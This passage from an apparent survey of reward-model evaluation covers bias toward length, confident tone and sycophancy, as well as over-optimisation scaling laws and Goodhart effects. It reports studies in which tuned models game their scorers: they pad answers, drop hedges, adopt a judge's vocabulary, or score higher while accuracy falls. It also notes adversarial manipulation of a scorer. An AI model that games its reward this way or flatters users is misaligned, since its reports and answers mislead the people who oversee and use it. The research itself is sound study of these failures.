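Two studies from 2024 had already found that a reward model's accuracy was an incomplete guide to the quality of the tuned model. Frick and colleagues checked their benchmark against human votes on the tuned models. They had nine reward models each pick preferred and rejected answers to the same 8,000 prompts, then used each set of pairs to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the nine tuned models and three untuned ones. Five tuned models scored above the original Llama model, and the other four scored below it by less than the margin of error. The reward models all ranked in the upper part of the original RewardBench, but within this group a higher RewardBench score went with a worse result in the human votes.

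Accuracy on PPE's human votes best predicted the later results, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose slightly, to 0.80, when the researchers used each reward model's weakest categories instead of its average. They suggest this is because training can exploit a weakness in any one area. Both correlations are based on nine cases, and the usual 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They are also the best of many combinations the researchers tried, so a new set of reward models would probably show a weaker relationship.

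How well a reward model ranked the 20 language models in PPE had almost no relation to how well it worked in training. Frick and colleagues suggest that ranking whole models is too coarse a test of usefulness for training, because DPO learns from individual pairs of responses. For evaluation, ranking is the relevant test, because a researcher wants to know the order of the models. A reward model's success in training is therefore not evidence that it ranks language models well.

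Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, looked at the link between accuracy and outcome under more controlled conditions. They trained ten reward models on the same data after reversing different shares of the human choices. Each reward model in turn served as the reference judgement, and the other nine as imperfect proxies for it. For every combination they calculated

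share of possible gain = (gain on the reference from optimising the proxy) / (gain on the reference from optimising the reference itself)

If optimising the reference directly would raise its score by 2 points and optimising the proxy raises it by 1.5, the proxy achieves 75% of the gain. The proxy's accuracy had a rank correlation with this share of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate proxies generally did better, but proxies with nearly the same accuracy could lead to quite different results. Accuracy predicted the share slightly better when Wen and colleagues tested on five answers per prompt instead of two. Because the reference was itself a reward model, the study doesn't measure agreement with people, but it shows that accuracy and outcome can be loosely connected even without human inconsistency.

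### Should reward models replace evaluation metrics?

Gehrmann argues that researchers who build reward models and those who build evaluation metrics are working separately on the same problem. Both want an automatic score that matches human judgement, but fewer than 10% of the citations he counted went from one field to the other. To illustrate what the fields miss as a result, he tested CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, on a benchmark where reward models had struggled to judge difficult translations. On translations from English into Chinese, it chose the better version in 86% of cases, against 80% for GPT-4o. On translations into English from German and Chinese, it scored 59% for both, while GPT-4o scored 71% and 77% respectively. So an older specialised metric can beat a large general model on some tasks, and in a separate test on summaries, a specialised metric also beat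 the LLM judges.

He recommends that the two fields share their methods for collecting ratings, handling ties, checking calibration and measuring answer-level agreement. He includes RewardBench 2 among the benchmarks that neglect the answer level and describes its accuracy as closer to a system-level measure. That description doesn't fit well, because the benchmark scores a reward model on picking the best of a few answers to each prompt, not on ranking language models.

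Despite this overlap, Gehrmann doesn't want one kind of tool to replace the other. His main reason is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A reward model used in training is a target by design, which makes it a poor measure of the model it trained. He also warns that if all developers used the same few scorers for both training and evaluation, they would optimise for the same narrow set of qualities.

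Unlike a metric for one defined quality, a reward model may also reflect its developer's policies, such as which requests a chatbot should refuse. Two companies with different policies could each have a good reward model and still disagree about which chatbot is better. Sharing methods would make these differences easier to detect but wouldn't remove them.

### Comparing two models with an imperfect scorer

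A researcher might use a reward model with a published accuracy of 69% to test whether a tuned model is better than the one it started from. If that accuracy holds for these two models and the errors fall equally on both, the formula above applies. The model that wins more of the reward model's comparisons is then the one people would prefer more often, and its true lead is larger than the measured one.

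A reward model can agree with people on most prompts and still pick the wrong model if its errors favour one side. Suppose people prefer model A's answer on 400 of 1,000 prompts and model B's on the other 600. The reward model agrees with them on 90% of the prompts where they prefer A, but on only 55% of those where they prefer B. Its accuracy is 69% (360 + 330 = 690 prompts). But it picks A on 630 prompts, the 360 where people agree and 270 where they prefer B. A therefore appears to win 63% of the comparisons, although people prefer B on 60% of the prompts. Adding more prompts would make the wrong result look more certain without correcting it.

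Uneven errors like these can arise when a scorer rewards a feature that one model's answers have more of, such as length or a confident style. The model a scorer was built on can also matter. Malik and colleagues used reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu to rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. The reward models built on each family ranked that family's answers somewhat higher than the other reward models did. The preference was slight, but it could decide a close comparison, so using a Llama-based scorer to compare a Llama model with a Qwen model is questionable.

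Researchers also usually exclude ties when they measure a reward model's accuracy, so the reported figure doesn't show how it scores answers that people would find equally good. A comparison on new prompts includes such pairs, and the reward model will almost always score one answer higher. If people see no difference on half the prompts, and the reward model consistently scores one language model's style higher on those prompts, that model could gain a clear lead that readers wouldn't notice.

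A researcher can test for uneven errors by asking people to judge a random sample of answer pairs from the two models, A and B, without telling them which model wrote which answer. The researcher then measures how often the reward model agrees with people where they preferred A's answer, how often it agrees where they preferred B's, and which model's answers it tends to score higher where they saw no difference. With 100 pairs in each of the first two groups, each agreement rate has a standard error of at most 5 points. That is precise enough to detect a gap like the one between 90% and 55%, but not a bias of a few points, which could still reverse the order of two closely matched models.

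## Which features of an answer raise its score without making it better?

Reward models often give higher scores to answers that are longer, more elaborately formatted, more confident or more agreeable to the user, even when those answers are no more correct. People sometimes prefer answers with these qualities, so a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward them. The reward model is biased when it gives a quality more credit than the reference judgement would. Such biases are one source of the uneven errors that can make a reward model rank the wrong language model first.

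### Separating style from correctness

In much preference data, style and quality are correlated. Researchers often take the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, and strong chat models tend to write long, well-formatted answers. A reward model can therefore pick the better answer in most pairs just by recognising the style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark designed so that this shortcut fails.

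RM-Bench starts with a correct and an incorrect answer to the same prompt, mostly both written by GPT-4o. For mathematics and code, it uses many sampled answers to find one that passes an automatic check and one that fails. For general questions, GPT-4o inserted factual errors, which human annotators then verified. GPT-4o also wrote each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect version gives nine pairs. In the easy condition the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in the normal condition the styles match, and in the hard condition the incorrect answer is more elaborate.

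In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a one-sentence answer with the correct term for what Schrödinger's cat illustrates, quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

The table gives pairwise accuracy for four of the nearly 40 scorers that Liu, Yao and colleagues tested.

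| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best average, but it did slightly worse than guessing in the hard condition. It scored 28.4% on hard mathematics pairs and 30.7% on hard code pairs. A rough calculation shows that an elaborate style counted about as much as correctness for this model. Its three accuracies are 2.09, 1.08 and −0.14 on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)). Correctness alone contributes 1.08, a style advantage adds 1.01, and a style disadvantage subtracts 1.22.

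SOLAR, a chat model used as a scorer, shows the opposite pattern. It was most accurate when the wrong answer was the elaborate one, which suggests that it marks elaborate answers down. A good result in the hard condition therefore doesn't prove that a scorer ignores style. Its easy and hard results should also be close.

The hard condition probably overstates the problem somewhat, because the short answers are summaries. On general questions they averaged 40 tokens, against more than 350 for the detailed versions. A correct summary may leave out things a reader would want, so the scorer has to put correctness ahead of completeness as well as style. The normal condition doesn't have this difficulty, and the Skywork model still missed a quarter of the errors there.

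*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on the hard condition and found a mean accuracy of 52.5%. This is not good evidence of progress since the 2024 study, because the two studies evidently calculated accuracy differently. RM-Mistral-7B and InternLM2-7B appear in both, and they scored 10 and 13 points higher in the later one. Within the later study, the scorer from the newest family, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, did best with 60.0%. It scored only 22.9% on a set of Chatbot Arena votes selected because style and human preference conflict. That result can't be generalized to ordinary votes, but it does show that the newer scorer still relies on style. Editing only the final layer of each reward model to reduce its dependence on features such as length and confidence raised the mean hard accuracy to 60.8%.

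Reward models can respond to the writing habits of particular language models as well as to formatting. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for this by measuring how much more probable each answer was under one language model than under nine others. The correlation between this measure and reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for some of the ten language models. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models pick up these habits from preference data that the same model families helped to write.

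### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced length bias to the training pairs. In each of its three preference datasets, the preferred answer was slightly more likely to be the longer one. The reward models trained on those pairs favored longer answers much more strongly. Their scores correlated with length at 0.72 on web questions (WebGPT), 0.55 on technical questions (Stack) and 0.67 on conversations (RLCD).

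They then balanced the data so that longer answers no longer won more often. On the web questions, the correlation fell to −0.13 and pairwise accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so that reward model had apparently learned little besides length. On the conversations, balancing hardly changed the correlation, so an imbalance in the data can't be the only cause. Another intervention cut the correlation on web questions to 0.35 without reducing accuracy, which suggests that a reward model can learn something better than length from the same comparisons.

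Older and newer reward models differ most in how length affects their scores. Fein and colleagues took school mathematics problems and compared an incorrect answer with each of two correct ones, a concise version of about 170 words and a padded version of about 480. A model that scored only correctness would rank the two correct versions above the incorrect answer equally often. An older Open Assistant reward model, built on DeBERTa, did no better than chance with the concise version but ranked the padded version above the incorrect answer far more often. Several newer models were more likely to reject a correct answer when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

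The apparent size of the length bias also depends on which answers a researcher compares. Across all the answers in RewardBench 2, the correlation between score and length was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top scorer on that benchmark. Some of this correlation may come from differences between prompts. When Fein and colleagues scored 64 answers to each prompt in another test set, the within-prompt correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five scorers. The within-prompt correlation is more relevant for comparing two models on the same prompts, though even a weak correlation can matter if one model writes answers twice as long.

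### Confident tone

A rater who doesn't check the facts will probably find a direct answer more helpful than a hedged one. Direct answers may also be right more often in the training data, so a reward model could learn that directness is a sign of quality.

Fein and colleagues tested the effect of hedging by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of otherwise identical answers. When the correct answer carried this hedge and the incorrect one did not, the scorers' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five scorers significantly preferred the direct one, although they should have preferred the hedged one because it at least warns the reader. A fine-tuned model could therefore raise its reward on questions it can't answer just by leaving out such hedges.

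The researchers also labelled each answer as low, medium or high confidence, and checked whether scorers favoured the high-confidence label more on questions they had judged correctly. The correlation ranged from about zero for the DeBERTa model to 0.35 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, so even the better scorers only weakly distinguish justified confidence from unjustified confidence.

### Agreement with the user

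Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that both people and preference models sometimes chose a convincingly written answer that endorsed a user's mistaken belief over a correct one. The paper also found that, in best-of-n sampling, the preference model for Anthropic's Claude 2 consistently selected more sycophantic answers than a version of the scorer meant to avoid sycophancy.

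The usual explanation is that raters like to hear that they are right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked this in three sets of human comparisons. An LLM judge placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more validating exceeded the share in which it was less validating by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data), 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Ties on the scale were the most common result in all three.

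The preference for validation is weak overall, and often appears where agreement is appropriate, such as when the user's claim is true. But when users made moral or interpersonal claims that the judge considered invalid, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters favoured the less validating one by 2.3 points. A reward model could therefore learn to score validation quite differently depending on which group's ratings it was trained on.

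Reward models can learn to favour sycophancy from a language model's preferences as well as from those of human raters. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to preferences that the language model Gemma produced while following a written constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy. The reward model still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Because it scores answers on named criteria, the researchers could see the error and refit the model with a rule that undesirable behaviours may not receive positive weights.

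To measure the bias in current scorers, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's message. They kept only questions the scorer got right without a suggestion, so following a wrong suggestion was clearly an error. The table shows how often the scorer followed a wrong suggestion.

| Reward model | Followed a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa (Open Assistant) | 63% |
| Allen-Llama-3.1-8B | 58% |
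| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 43% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 31% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 24% |

The newer scorers do better than the DeBERTa model, but even the best follows a wrong suggestion about a quarter of the time. The three Skywork models share a training procedure but started from different language models, so the choice of starting model evidently affects the size of the bias. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and hedging biases by removing a single direction from the scorer's internal representation. The same method failed on sycophancy because it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

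### What a regression can reveal

The tests so far change one feature at a time. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, instead estimated the effect of many features at once on answers that already existed. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the answers in 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two were intended goals, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were features such as eloquence and positive sentiment that a reward model might learn by accident. They then fitted

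score = constant for the prompt + sum of (weight × feature) + error

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not. The constant for the prompt absorbs the c(x) that Bradley-Terry training leaves open, so the weights reflect differences between answers to the same prompt.

They fitted this to an Open Assistant reward model before and after it had trained on HH-RLHF. The weight on harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, as its developers intended. The weight on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so the reward for eloquence came from the model's earlier training, either on other comparison data or as a language model.

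An eloquent answer may also be clearer or better organised in ways that the 19 labels miss, so a positive weight doesn't prove bias. The labels also come from a language model, and Revel and colleagues found some of them unstable when they changed the labeller. They got more direct evidence by having another language model change the tone of a random 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning, and then comparing the scores again. Agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. When the preferred answer became less positive in tone, the odds of a new disagreement rose by 13%, which is a small effect but one that comes from wording alone.

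### A gain that comes only from longer answers

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model and its mean reward on held-out prompts rises from 0.25 to 0.75. Sorting the answers by length gives this table.

| Answer length | Mean score, either model | Starting model's answers | Tuned model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 0.0 | 60% | 10% |
| 150 words | 0.5 | 30% | 30% |
| 250 words | 1.0 | 10% | 60% |

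The two models score the same within each row, so the tuned model gains 0.5 points only because more of its answers are in the bottom row. Length matching compares answers of similar length and averages the differences, which here gives a gain of zero.

A regression uses the same information without sorting answers into groups. For each prompt, the researcher subtracts the starting model's score and length from the tuned model's, and fits

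difference in score = γ + δ · (difference in length)

Here δ is the reward for extra length and γ is the gain that would remain if the lengths were equal. In the example, each extra 100 words adds 0.5 points, and the tuned model's answers are 100 words longer on average (200 against 100). Length therefore accounts for the whole 0.5-point gain, so γ is zero.

Singhal and colleagues found a real case close to this one. On the web questions, PPO raised average length from 100 to 230 tokens and the mean reward by 0.82 points. When they compared answers within bands of 20 tokens, the gain was 0.02 points, so about 2% of it remained. The share that remained was 27% on the conversations and 53% on the technical questions. The 2% figure depends on few answers, because the two models' answers barely overlapped in length. With a higher KL penalty, they overlapped more and the share was 15%. If every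 tuned answer is much longer than every original one, neither matching nor regression can reliably separate the effect of length from that of other changes.

Researchers can add other features to the regression if they can count them. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the symbols that mark bold text. Vagueness and jargon are harder to count, so *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite answers with more or less of them. The paper instructs the model to keep the length roughly the same when it makes a vague answer more specific, so that the effect of length isn't mistaken for the effect of vagueness.

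Checking only length can miss a model's shift to another feature that raises its score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalised long answers while training a small Llama model against a Skywork scorer. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, the model did not become overconfident or less accurate. They recommend reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy together, along with correctness.

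### When people do want length or warmth

A longer answer may contain a step that the shorter one left out, and a user who describes a bereavement may reasonably want sympathy, so removing all the reward for length or warmth would also remove real improvements. Singhal and colleagues accept that length can be a legitimate goal, and one of their experiments, which trained a model on the web questions with a reward based on length alone, supports this. Simulated raters preferred its answers to the SFT model's 56% of the time, almost the same as the 58% for PPO with a learned reward model. But when the researchers picked the longest of eight SFT answers, the win rate was 48%, although those answers were longer still. Something other than word count evidently affected the raters' preferences, perhaps more descriptive writing.

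Comparing how much the scorer and people each favor a feature shows how much of the scorer's reward for it is bias. Because differences in Bradley-Terry scores predict the log-odds of people's choices, a researcher can collect human choices on some of the same pairs and use logistic regression to estimate how much each extra 100 words raises those log-odds. If the scorer's figure is 0.5 and the human figure is 0.3, then people would endorse 0.3 of the 0.5 points gained in the example, and the other 0.2 is bias. This assumes that the scorer's differences are on the right scale, which the researcher can test with the same human choices.

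However, human choices are a poor standard when the raters share the reward model's bias. A reward model that matched Chatbot Arena voters perfectly would also match their preference for answers that affirm invalid moral claims. For moral advice, or for facts that raters don't check, the researcher needs to compare the reward model's scores with expert ratings or verified answers.

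## Why does the score drift from human judgement as training goes on?

Training makes high-scoring answers more common, so a fault in the reward model that hardly affects a language model's first answers may matter a great deal later. The score can then keep rising while people's opinion of the answers levels off or falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once it is made a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the law's modern wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and its main ideas to earlier work, including a 1975 paper on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart.

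Over-optimisation is the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while human ratings of the answers fall. Drift does not always reach this stage. Random error in the scores only makes progress look larger than it is, but quality can fall once training produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from.

### Selecting on a noisy score

Suppose the true quality of a model's possible answers to one prompt is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the reward score is true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with the same variance. The scores then have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers (best-of-16) raises the reward score by about 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.5 points.

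Only half of that gain is real. An answer can come top because it is good or because its error happens to be large, and selection favours both. For normal quality and error, Gao and colleagues give the rule

expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

When the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so true quality rises by about 1.25 points. A perfect judge choosing among the same 16 answers would raise it by 1.77 points.

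Drawing 1,000 answers and keeping the highest-scoring one would raise the score by about 4.6 points and true quality by about 2.3. The score exaggerates the improvement more as selection increases. Under these assumptions, though, more selection never makes the answers worse, so a fall in quality must have another cause.

### Moving outside the scorer's training data

A reward model learns to score quality from a limited range of answers, so the relation between score and quality may change as a developer optimises harder. The rule above assumes that it stays the same. Gao and colleagues imagine training data in which longer answers are always better. A reward model could learn from this data to score length, and go on rewarding it in answers longer than any it was trained on, where extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues had seen tuned models write very long answers when short ones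 would have been better.

A feature can also predict quality without causing it. If informative answers tend to be long, length is a reasonable clue that an answer is informative. But a language model that learns to pad its answers makes them longer without adding information.

Gao and colleagues use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of Goodhart effects. These two problems are its extremal and causal kinds, and selection on random error is its regressional kind. In the fourth kind, adversarial, a model actively manipulates its scorer. Gao and colleagues considered the models in their experiments too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for more capable models.

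### What people thought of heavily optimised summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used human ratings to observe the decline. They trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then used PPO to tune several language models against an early version of it. Each language model had a different KL penalty, so some moved much further from the starting model than others. Raters compared the models' summaries with those written by the posts' authors.

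Light optimisation against the reward model produced summaries that raters liked better. With further optimisation, the raters' approval fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually higher scores went with lower approval. A developer who picked the highest-scoring model would have rejected less optimised models that people preferred.

Moderate optimisation still worked very well. Raters preferred a tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the original authors' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times as large that had only had supervised training. Over-optimisation is therefore a reason to limit training against a reward model and check the results, but not to avoid it altogether.

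Stiennon and colleagues also tested ROUGE, the word-overlap metric. When they used it to choose summaries in best-of-n, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than with reward models. ROUGE agreed with raters about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, on pairs from the model tuned with human feedback. Their reward models still agreed with raters on 62% of those pairs. A scorer that is accurate on one model's answers may therefore be less accurate on the answers of a model tuned from it, so researchers should measure accuracy again after tuning.

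### The shape of the curve

Mapping this rise and fall in detail would take many human ratings, so Gao and colleagues instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the reference judgement and called its output the gold score. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept 10% for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

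The gold score typically rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the change in the gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the initial improvement, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both can vary with the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of training data. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculate the KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of draws and all logarithms are natural.

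With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain in the first formula peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2. At that point the KL divergence is 4, which takes about 148 draws, and the gold score is 1 point above its starting level. With about 22,000 draws, d reaches 3 and the gain falls to 0.75. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, then tested it with up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

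Larger proxies reached higher gold scores and lost less to over-optimisation. More training comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly did better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar change in the gold score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though the researchers thought this might depend on their settings.

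"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports finding no formula that satisfactorily fitted the proxy scores, which come from the reward model used in training. A steadily rising proxy score doesn't show where the gold score, the study's stand-in for human judgement, peaks. A researcher who records only the proxy score therefore can't tell whether a model is still improving or already getting worse.

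The gold score, however, comes from a model rather than from people. If that model overrates confident mistakes, an increase in them would look like progress in the experiment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also note that reward models' errors may be substantially correlated, which could keep the results from carrying over to real raters. The gold model and the proxies were all built on GPT-3 models, so they may share mistakes that people wouldn't make, in which case the experiment would understate the drift. Stiennon and colleagues' ratings are better evidence that people's approval can fall, while the synthetic experiment is more informative about the shape of the curve.

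### How much optimisation the data can support

Over-optimisation can happen without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's win rates in place of a gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Correcting for answer length during training did not remove the decline in win rates, and might have made it worse.

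Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, examined how the attainable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In a simplified mathematical model with M comparisons and a limit K on KL divergence, they proved that the best possible gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

The smaller of K and log M limits the attainable gain. Once K is well above log M, moving further from the starting model adds risk without raising that limit. More data raises log M only slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by 40%, from about 2.5 to 3.6.

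The researchers tested this prediction with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and, for each proxy, found the number of draws that gave the highest average gold score. The peaks followed the predicted curve closely, with an R² of 0.992 in the main experiment (1 would be a perfect fit). But a curve in log M without the square root fit almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, and fit slightly better than the predicted curve when the smallest proxy was trained on noisy labels. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the gain grows slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

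Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and did not train the language model itself. They also needed the gold score to find each peak. A developer who has only the proxy can't find the peak this way, and may end up with a smaller gain than the formula describes.

### A proxy that rewarded sounding like a lawyer

The score can stop tracking quality very early in training if the proxy measures only appearances. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used reinforcement learning to tune Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy was a hand-written formula, not a learned reward model. It gave points for citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right.

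Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the proxy score rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.50 to 0.33. After all 476 steps, accuracy on a separate set of 320 questions was 0.07, compared with 0.50 before training.

The share of responses with a readable "yes" or "no" fell from 90% to 11%, which accounts for the whole drop in accuracy, so the model had not necessarily become worse at law. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, and responses could not exceed 256 tokens. Because the proxy rewarded length, responses grew to fill that limit, and many were probably cut off before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk could not distinguish this from a learned tendency to avoid answering. When the model answered, it was right 66% of the time, against 56% before, but the 66% is based on only about 35 answers.

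This was a single training run with a deliberately poor proxy, so it can't show how quickly a learned reward model would fail. It does show that a score can rise even when the model has an obvious fault that the score doesn't measure. Counting the missing answers would have been enough to find the fault in this run.

### When an imperfect proxy does no harm

Some errors don't affect optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals true quality plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the answers are in the right order, so best-of-n picks the same ones it would pick using true quality. The same is true of the prompt-specific constants that Bradley-Terry training leaves undetermined.

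The damage depends on whether the reward model overrates the answers that optimisation makes more common. According to work by Khalaf and colleagues, cited by Wahi, quality may improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline from the start, or decline before improving as selection gets stronger.

How far a language model has moved from the starting model also doesn't determine whether its score still matches human judgement. The model can change a lot while the reward model stays accurate, or change only slightly and exploit an error in the reward model.

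Sometimes the score rises while quality stays the same. In a production case Wahi describes, an automatic change to a system's prompt raised an LLM judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but its precision at identifying defects had not changed. Wahi's paper is a theoretical comparison with no new language-model experiments, so it can't establish how common each outcome is. A researcher has to measure the reference judgement at several points in training to find out which is happening.

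### Training, choosing and reporting with one scorer

A developer may use the same reward model to train a language model, choose among checkpoints (versions saved during training), and report the final result. Using it for training and checkpoint selection changes what the reported score means.

| How the developer has already used the scorer | What this does to the reported score |
|---|---|
| Not at all | The scorer's ordinary errors and biases remain |
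| To choose a checkpoint | The score is partly luck, and the choice favours checkpoints that benefit from the scorer's biases |
| To train the model | The answers have changed to suit the scorer, including on new prompts |

Choosing among checkpoints produces a smaller version of the best-of-16 effect. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their mean scores have independent sampling errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest will score about 0.15 above the true average by chance. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts removes that exaggeration, but a reward model biased towards long answers will favour them on the fresh prompts too.

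Choosing a checkpoint by its reward model score is riskier if the same reward model was also used in training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy score kept rising after the gold score had peaked, so picking the highest proxy score would tend to select a checkpoint past its best. A small human comparison of several checkpoints is safer. The developer then needs new prompts, and preferably another measure, for the final report.

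### What people found in CogEvol's pages

*CogEvol* (2026), an education-software developer's technical report on its own models, describes a scorer used in both training and evaluation. The models turn a course description into slides or an interactive web page, such as a simulation or a game. For web pages, the reward combines automatic checks with ratings from vision-language models, which can judge images. This reward has the same role in training as a reward model trained on preference pairs, though it isn't one.

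An early version of the reward was based only on static images of the pages, which led to games that looked convincing but didn't work. The developers then added a program that operates a page's controls, and gave zero to pages that failed its basic checks. Under the old reward, a model with 27 billion parameters had seemed to lose 9.7 points on games during training. Under the new reward, the loss was 36 points, leaving the model at 18.8 out of 100. A model trained with the new reward scored 57.6.

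The developers also used the new reward to score their benchmark of 500 web pages. The released model averaged 63.7, against 59.6 for the version trained on the old reward, and none of its pages failed the basic checks. But when people tested 30 of its pages by hand, they found only 20 fully usable and three unusable, meaning blank, impossible to enter or with a broken main activity. The hand-tested pages came from different requests, so the failure rates aren't directly comparable, but three failures in 30 would be very unlikely if the true rate were close to the benchmark's zero in 500. The automatic checks therefore probably miss faults that people notice when they work through a page.

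There are also signs of real improvement. A build from before the new reward had six unusable pages out of 24. The samples are small and the requests differed, so *CogEvol* treats the comparison only as an indication of the direction of change. Some problems that the reward did not measure, such as mixed languages on a page, occurred in both rounds.

In a second check, people rated 128 pages for overall quality without seeing the reward scores. The rank correlation between the two was 0.75, so the reward and the people ranked the pages in a fairly similar order. But on a scale from 0 to 1, the average reward was 0.54 and the average human rating was 0.25, so a reward of 0.54 didn't mean that people thought a page was about average. The developers attribute the gap to people using the low end of the scale more.

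The correlation may be somewhat inflated. The pages came from only eight prompts, and the developers used the same measure of agreement to choose the instructions for their automatic judges. The sample also included pages from a small model before it had any reinforcement learning. Agreement on those pages is weak evidence of how accurately the reward scores pages from a model trained against it.

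EE-Eval, an outside test, compares the structure of an interactive page with a version that experts have approved. The model trained on the new reward scored 57.5 on it, slightly below the 58.0 of the model trained on the old reward, although it led by 4.1 points on the developer's own benchmark. It also produced more pages that ran without browser errors, 123 out of 127 compared with 116. These results suggest that the new reward made pages more reliable, but they don't show a general improvement in quality.

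### Why a second reward model is only partly independent

A researcher who has optimised against one reward model might report the score of another. This helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. In the best-of-16 example, selection raised the first score by 2.5 points and true quality by 1.25. Let a second scorer have errors of the same variance, with a correlation of ρ with the first scorer's errors. On average it will show a gain of

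1.25 × (1 + ρ)

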